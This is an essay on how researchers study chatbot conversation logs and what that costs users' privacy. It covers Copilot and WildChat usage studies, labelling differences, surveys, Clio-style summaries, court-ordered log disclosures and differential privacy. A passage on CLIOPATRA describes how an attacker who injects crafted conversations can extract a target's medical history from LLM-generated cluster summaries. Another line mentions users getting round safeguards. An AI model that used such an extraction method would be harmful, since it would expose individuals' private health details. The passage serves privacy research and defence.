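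Hicke and Tomlinson mainly used conversations from January to September 2024 with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which recognises users by their logins and cookies. The data did not mark a person's first conversation, so they excluded everyone who appeared before April and treated the rest as new users.

They then took two samples. The first had about 1,000 conversations from each day (175,061 in all) and showed how Copilot's users changed as a group. The second had every conversation from 11,905 people (812,650 in all). For this sample, they picked about 250 people who had used Copilot on one day, 250 who had used it on two, and so on up to 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation and whether the user's task was completed. To measure individual change, they split each person's active days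 into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

Over six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of the group's tasks, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. One possible explanation is that people were learning to do more with Copilot.

But individual users hardly changed. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and their completion rate rose by 0–2%. The changes in these measures for the group as a whole were about three times as large as those for individuals, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

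New users can change a group's average even when no individual changes. Suppose 100 early users ask for text in 5% of their conversations, and 100 people who join later ask for it in 15%. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the average doubles to 10% when the second group arrives. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who joined Copilot later did behave differently from earlier users. Heavy users also differed from light users in their first conversations, so practice can't explain most of that gap. With anonymous conversations, the researchers could have seen the group's trend but not the reason for it.

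### How WildChat's users differed

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat-4.8M, treating each hashed IP address as a user. After they removed addresses that several people probably shared, 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses remained. That is about 1.4 conversations per address, so most addresses have too few conversations to measure change over time. A person whose address changes is also counted as a new user, which makes experienced people look like beginners.

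The two services attracted very different conversations, even among people active on ten days or fewer:

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's heavy users (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.19) than its light users (0.28). Some trends also ran in opposite directions. Complex research fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of tasks in WildChat. Over time, Copilot's users covered 10–30% fewer purposes and subjects in their conversations, while WildChat's light and moderate users covered more.

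Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical users. They are probably right, but Copilot's users may not be typical either. Copilot belongs to a search engine, which would explain why about half or more of its tasks were factual lookups. Both datasets support the main finding that individuals change little, although WildChat's evidence is much weaker because of the addresses.

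### Longer histories

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found more change by following people for longer. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to download and share their complete ChatGPT histories, a method called data donation. Participants also gave their age and gender. The 202,590 conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026. Most took place before the study began, so the payment can't have influenced those conversations.

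For 449 of these people, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months later. The proportion of conversations in which people mainly shared emotions, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for 81% of the users.

Habits can therefore change, at least over a year or two. Hicke and Tomlinson may have missed this because they had only six months of data, or because they measured what people used Copilot for rather than how they talked to it. But ChatGPT also changed greatly over those 20 months, so the histories can't show whether people became more comfortable with chatbots or were responding to better models. The participants did paid online tasks, so they may not be typical of their countries.

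Companies sometimes compare new users with long-standing ones instead of following the same people over time. For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users'. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also adjusted for things like country and model.

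Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice. It also acknowledges that early users may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. Hicke and Tomlinson's results make the latter two explanations more likely, since completion barely rose when they followed the same people over time. But the two studies covered different products and measured success differently.

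OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, the opposite of the narrowing on Copilot. A chatbot that can do more each year may give people reasons to try new tasks, whereas six months with Copilot may not have.

### What the companies found

OpenAI and Anthropic have far more data than outside researchers, and both report a shift towards personal use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes an OpenAI sample of 100,000 consumer conversations in which the share about work fell steadily from July 2024 through December 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026. OpenAI also reports that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task at work as they are outside work, where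 they most often want information.

Anthropic found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's website between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays. Computing and mathematical tasks were still the largest category, at 35%. In June, Anthropic began sorting conversations by what Claude produced, and the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

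Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, in which 27% of use was for work. Among their Indian participants the share was 18.5%, probably because they were younger and more of them were students.

### The same conversations under different labels

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella show how much depends on the labels, because they sorted the same donated conversations in several ways:

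| Labels | Results |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's topics | Practical guidance 28.8%, seeking information 22.0%, writing 21.5%, technical help 8.5% |
| Anthropic's purposes | Personal 55–64% depending on the country; work 20.8% and coursework 19.6% overall |
| Groups of similar conversations, found separately in each country | Largest group: health in Brazil (9.2%) and India (8.0%), Urdu–English translation in Pakistan (7.2%) |

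Each of these descriptions leaves out detail, though none is wrong. OpenAI's scheme, for example, can count both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice as practical guidance. Those categories alone would not show that religion was a common subject in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in India or Brazil.

Two studies can also use the same label for different things. OpenAI counts a message as "expressing" only if the user isn't seeking information or action. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a looser definition and found that "expressing" conversations had grown to roughly a fifth of the total. One of the two researchers read 100 of these conversations from each country, and nearly all contained a request. Under OpenAI's definition, many of these messages would probably belong in other categories, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

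Three recent studies of scientists show the problem. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) found that data analysis was the main use in 207,000 research sessions. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and list general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts as uses. Scientists may well choose different chatbots for different jobs, but the studies also categorized scientific work differently.

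### What users think but don't write

Logs can show that scientists often use Claude for data analysis, but not how important they think that analysis is. Researchers surveyed by Anthropic ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected people's thoughts during conversations with chatbots. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Each participant chose two tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 models. Participants could attach notes explaining why they had sent a message or how they felt about a reply, and the chatbot never received these notes. The dataset has 2,155 conversations with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes.

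One participant asked for help preparing for a trip. According to the notes, they were anxious because they had little experience of international travel, and they thought the chatbot's checklist was generic and didn't account for the conference they were attending. Their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown, so a researcher with just the log would see an ordinary follow-up.

A language model scored how fully users' messages conveyed their thoughts, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average was 3.22 for the reason behind a message and 2.00 for the reaction to the previous reply. Three leading models also guessed the thoughts from the conversation, and their guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions on a similar scale.

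The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages, so at least 550 dissatisfied reactions left no complaint that the researchers could detect in the log. A small model also scored higher on Arena-Hard when trained on replies revised using the notes (48.1) than on replies revised using follow-up messages (43.6). Some of this gain may come from having more complaints to learn from.

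Hidden dissatisfaction may be less common in everyday use than Jin, Li and colleagues found. People asked to react to replies may find faults they would normally ignore, and someone who has just written a complaint in a private note may feel less need to repeat it to the chatbot. By asking for people's thoughts, the researchers learned much more about intentions but made the conversations less natural.

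### Did the chatbot help?

Users often leave without comment, so researchers usually have a language model judge whether a conversation succeeded. Hicke and Tomlinson tested such judgments on a sample of conversations. Two people agreed 62% of the time on whether the task was complete, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with one person 52% of the time and with the other 39%. The sample deliberately included many conversations with rare labels. After adjusting for this, they estimated that the model would agree with one person on 72% of all conversations and with the other on 81%.

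Many of the "incomplete" conversations in WildChat had no task to complete, because the user had written something like "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion partly as a measure of how concrete the request was. Heavy users may have higher completion rates only because their requests were more concrete. No one could tell from the text alone whether a suggested repair worked or a job application succeeded.

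Some logs contain a little more evidence of whether an answer was useful. The data in Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* show which parts of a report people open, which citations they click, and which reports they return to days later. A return visit is better evidence than silence, though people also return to reports that contain mistakes.

### Adding surveys and experiments to logs

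Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to logs of their Claude use. It sampled up to 20 sessions from each person and left out anyone with fewer than five. People who more often gave Claude whole tasks to complete were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and four other aspects of work. Anthropic needed the survey to learn what people expected, but the logs let it measure how they used Claude without relying on their own estimates.

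The respondents were far from typical workers. Only 12% were women, and about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. It is also unclear whether delegation leads to optimism or the reverse. Enthusiasts may be more willing to delegate their work, although the results changed little when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude.

Interviews are better than logs for learning what people hope for or fear. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an Israeli lawyer who uses AI to review contracts worries about losing the ability to read them unaided. The lawyer's chat logs might contain only contracts and no mention of this worry.

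To find out whether the lawyer is right, researchers would have to run an experiment that gives some people the chatbot at random and later tests everyone without it. In the linked survey, people who delegated heavily reported learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills while believing they are learning.

Anthropic is running a randomised experiment on whether access to its coding agent makes researchers more productive. It has published the initial survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists but not the experiment's results. Usage logs would be useful in such an experiment because some people who receive a tool hardly use it, and others may get something similar elsewhere.

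## Who gets to study the logs, and what does it cost users' privacy?

Anthropic could link survey answers to chat logs because it holds the logs. Most researchers have only public data. The largest public collections, such as WildChat-4.8M, hold a few million conversations. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Even if each user had only one conversation a week, ChatGPT would produce 4.8 million conversations in about 40 minutes.

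Outsiders therefore can't check most of what companies report about their users. For example, only OpenAI could find out that its forecast of calculator hacking was badly wrong, because nobody else can count how often it happens in ChatGPT. Outsiders can make rough estimates from WildChat, as Sheahan and Carroll showed, but they can't check those estimates against ChatGPT. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Company reports often answer the company's own questions, and public datasets contain too much casual use.

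### Personal details that survive the filter

Companies do have a good reason to keep conversations private. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 English conversations from WildChat for personal details. The WildChat team had already run software to remove these, but a second, commercial tool still found some in over 70% of users' queries.

That figure overstates the harm. The tool counted the names of organisations and fictional characters, and it mistook some code for web links. But when the researchers read the rarer finds, such as email and street addresses, almost all were correctly identified, including a passport number, and many belonged to real people.

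Deleting every name and number from the logs would still leave private information. Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive subjects, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that tools for finding personal details don't detect. The logs also contain details about people who never used the chatbot. One user pasted in a private email about a price negotiation, and another pasted in a recommendation letter with a student's marks. The tools detected personal details in about half of the translation requests, presumably because people translate real letters and documents.

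Linking several conversations can identify a person even without a name. Suppose someone mentions living in a town of 12,000 in one conversation, a job held by one person in 1,000 in another, and an illness that affects one in 100 in a third. If these facts are independent, about 12 people in the town have the job, and the expected number who also have the illness is 0.12, so the writer is probably the only person who fits all three. A neighbour who recognises the writer from the town and the job will learn about the illness.

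WildChat's hashed IP addresses make such links possible, but most addresses have very few conversations, so the risk falls mainly on heavy users.

### What users agreed to

WildChat's users had to agree to publication before they could type anything. People who create a public share link agree that others may read the page, but not that a researcher may copy it into a dataset. If they later delete the page, they can't delete the copies. Mireshghallah and colleagues criticise ShareGPT for collecting conversations without users' consent.

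Companies that train on their users' chats often do so by default. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic did not train on users' conversations by default in 2024. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (Field) reports that the company has since reversed this policy. It now uses consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opt out, and keeps the data for five years if they don't. ChatGPT's consumer users can also opt out of training. An opt-out setting produces far more data than asking for permission, but many people who never change the setting may not know it exists.

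Permission to train a model on conversations also doesn't determine who may read them. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled users about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

Advertising and analytics companies also receive some conversations. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, May 2026) tested 42 chatbot websites and recorded what each sent to outside trackers. Twenty-one sent conversation titles, and nine sent users' exact words. Many chatbots name each conversation after the user's request and put that name in the page title. Tracking scripts read page titles on ordinary websites too, but on a chatbot's site the title can summarize a private question. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that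 leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address. The researchers accepted every cookie request, so sites might send less about users who refuse cookies.

### Ways to give researchers access

Researchers can study conversations without a company publishing its logs, but every method hides something:

| Method | What researchers can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
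| Public release (WildChat) | Full conversations, which anyone can check | Who the users are |
| Totals and summaries (Anthropic's Clio) | Descriptions of groups of similar conversations, and the size of each group | Any single conversation, or one person over time |
| Metadata (the model marketplace OpenRouter) | Times, models, message lengths and billing countries | What people wrote |
| Public service (France's compar:IA) | Conversations and users' votes | Conversations removed for privacy |
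| Donation by users | One person's history, with their age and other answers | People who decline to take part |
| Commercial database (Aiso) | Conversations the company selects | How typical they are |

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, has language models read the conversations so that people don't have to. Tamkin and colleagues describe the process:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
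2. Software converts the answers to one question into lists of numbers and sorts them into clusters with k-means, the method Mehri and colleagues used to compare real and simulated users. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private information.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
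5. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" to help with a dark comedy.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real requests are vaguer than generated ones, so its accuracy on them is probably lower. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the final clusters contained no private information, which the team defined broadly enough to include facts about a village of 100 people or a business with 15.

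### Outside researchers try Clio

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use Clio: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their papers only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the groups could publish findings that embarrassed it.

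The groups were not fully independent, because Anthropic chose partners it already knew and made the final decision about which data to share. According to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic removed or edited 1.8–3.3% of the clusters it reviewed in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how users got round its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the question's poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

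The wording of a question matters a great deal because Clio answers every question about every conversation, even when the question is irrelevant. If the question is about users' attitudes to running, Clio might label someone who wants book recommendations as disliking running. Anyone reading the log would notice the mistake immediately, but the outside groups could not read the conversations. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved handing consequential work to Claude, but nobody outside Anthropic can reread those conversations to check the label.

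Every Clio study draws a new random sample, so researchers also lose one of the main advantages of logs, the ability to follow the same person from month to month as Hicke and Tomlinson did.

### Can summaries leak?

Totals can reveal the size of a category that the company withholds. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy breach only if it leads to a disclosure about a person, small group or organisation.

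Before publishing the three groups' data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success with a different attack. They ran their own copy of Clio on real WildChat conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. This was enough to extract the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted answers were almost always right. Fewer targets were vulnerable when the dataset was larger, but the automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

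Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know when the company was collecting data or what the researchers were asking. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know, and that the Imperial audit did not consider them as possible attackers.

Random sampling protects users more than either side suggests. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations from 250 million, each conversation would have a one in 1,000 chance of being included, and the attack can't reveal a conversation that isn't in the sample. This protection is much weaker for people who use Claude constantly, and for studies of a narrow subject that include most of the relevant conversations. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which should also make attacks harder.

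### Less text, or different owners

OpenRouter passes requests from users and developers to hundreds of models. For *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analysed over 100 trillion tokens of this traffic without seeing any text. They found that models with downloadable weights had grown to about a third of use by late 2025, but they could not tell whether users got good answers.

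OpenRouter used a classifier to label about 0.25% of prompts by topic, based on at most the first 1,000 characters of each. These prompts came only from customers who had agreed to analysis in return for a discount. People with confidential work are presumably less likely to agree, so the sample may not represent all customers, even if it is random among those who agreed.

The French government collects conversations itself through compar:IA, so no company decides what researchers may see. Termignon and colleagues report more than 300,000 visitors and 600,000 prompts by February 7, 2026. Visitors need no account, but must tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. Before publication, a language model checks each conversation for personal details. If it finds any, the team drops the whole conversation instead of blacking out the details. Anyone can report a published conversation that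 still contains personal details.

The French filter removes only about 5% of conversations, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues' tool found personal information in 70% of WildChat queries. The two tools look for different things, and pupils trying out a chatbot in class may reveal less about themselves, but the French filter could also be missing a lot. The conversations it removes probably include many questions about health, family and money, so researchers lose some of the material they would most like to study. The full data are available on request for research.

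Roy Chowdhury and Garimella relied on donated chat logs, as did Rutgers University. Donation gives researchers the most information about each person. Donors know who will receive their data and can refuse, which gives them more of a choice than a default setting does. But the people named in their chats have no such choice, and someone with an embarrassing history is unlikely to donate it. Anthropic has a more limited arrangement with people who take part in its interviews. Depending on the choices they make, it may share their answers with outside researchers. It may also combine the answers with summaries of their Claude use.

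Some companies license conversations and sell what they learn. Tannenbaum (2026), who works for Aiso, a company that helps brands appear in chatbots' answers, used its database in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*. Aiso says it has consent to use the conversations and has removed identifying details. It supplied 317 conversations chosen for their business interest, of which only 67 contained a distinct request for help with a purchase. In 18 of these, the user sent another message about the purchase, and none reported buying anything. Such a database is a poor basis for claims about users in general, and Tannenbaum does not make any.

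### Twenty million chats as evidence

Courts can force a company to share logs that it would not give to researchers. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a case that combines 16 lawsuits (National Law Review, 2026). They asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business customers' conversations.

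OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Another National Law Review article lists the three safeguards she considered sufficient: a sample of 20 million instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the data. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) objected that removing identifying details from so many records was technically complicated, and that handing the records over too early would greatly increase the privacy risk. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI publicly accused the Times of invading users' privacy.

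On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

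The publishers got the 20 million logs but say they are of little use. In July, they asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accuse of hiding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). They allege that OpenAI skewed the sample by replacing millions of the conversations they had requested, and removed so much text that the rest was "unusable" (*NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026*, 2026). In early November, the case was still awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

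The dispute gave researchers no access to the data, which is covered by the court's restrictions. But it suggests that publishing a log on this scale would be hard. Users may still be recognisable after light editing, and removing more text can also remove what readers are looking for.

### Chats as a bankrupt company's property

Users may trust one company with their conversations and later find that another company owns those conversations. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters and companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In November, state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

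The sale went ahead in early December, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform. The service will keep running and user data will move with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18. The objection therefore did not keep adults' chats out of the sale. Transferring the chats to a new operator is less drastic than publishing them or selling them separately, but users who confided in an AI companion did not choose its new owner.

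### Could a synthetic copy replace a private log?

A company could train a model on its private logs and publish conversations that the model generates instead of real users' messages. But language models can memorise parts of their training data, as Mireshghallah and colleagues point out, so a generated conversation might repeat a real person's story or phone number.

Differential privacy limits this risk mathematically. The company adds random noise during training so that no one person's data can have much effect on the result. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, then for any set S of possible results:

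P(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S | D′)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, if a result has a 1 in 1,000 chance without your conversations in the log, including them can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. Someone who reads the synthetic data therefore can't learn much about whether you were in the log or what you wrote.

The same limit removes detail from the synthetic copy. A request that only one person made can't reliably appear in it, because that would reveal the person's data. Common requests remain because many people make them. The copy might be good enough for studying cover letters but poor for studying rare illnesses, unusual failures or minority languages.

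Tamkin and colleagues judged formal guarantees of this kind hard to apply to Clio's written summaries and relied on several imperfect safeguards instead. Annamalai and colleagues argue that such safeguards will keep failing without a formal guarantee.

If only the share of each topic were published and a model wrote conversations to match, users' data would influence only the proportions, which looks safer. But these conversations would probably give a false picture of the behaviour that researchers can't observe elsewhere. Suh and Chang could still tell real logs apart after matching their topics, and simulated users write more, complain less and thank the chatbot more than real ones.

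### Should more researchers have access?

Wider access would let people check claims that they now have to take on trust from a company. It would also lead to different research, since Anthropic says its three partners pursued questions it would not have thought of. Withholding logs from researchers does not make them private, because trackers, opposing lawyers and the buyers of bankrupt companies can still obtain conversations.

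That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because one leak doesn't justify another. Publication also can't be reversed, since people may copy a dataset before its owner withdraws it. Better AI models may later identify people whom today's models can't. If users feared publication, they might stop asking about the subjects that make logs valuable, such as an illness or a failing marriage. Companies also have a self-interested reason for secrecy, because usage data can help competitors, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

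Many of the reasons for giving researchers access to logs don't require publishing them. A few researchers could check a company's figures by asking questions about the logs where they are stored, as Anthropic's partners did, but an independent body would choose the researchers. Someone outside the company should also read a small sample, with those users' permission, to check the labels. If 90% of the labels in a random sample of 200 conversations were correct, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. That would be precise enough to reveal a badly worded question, and it would mean showing 200 conversations to one outsider rather than publishing a million.

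This arrangement would not help universities or small companies that want to train a chatbot, because training needs the messages themselves. They still depend on collections like WildChat and compar:IA, whose users agreed to publication, and on finding enough people willing to agree to it.
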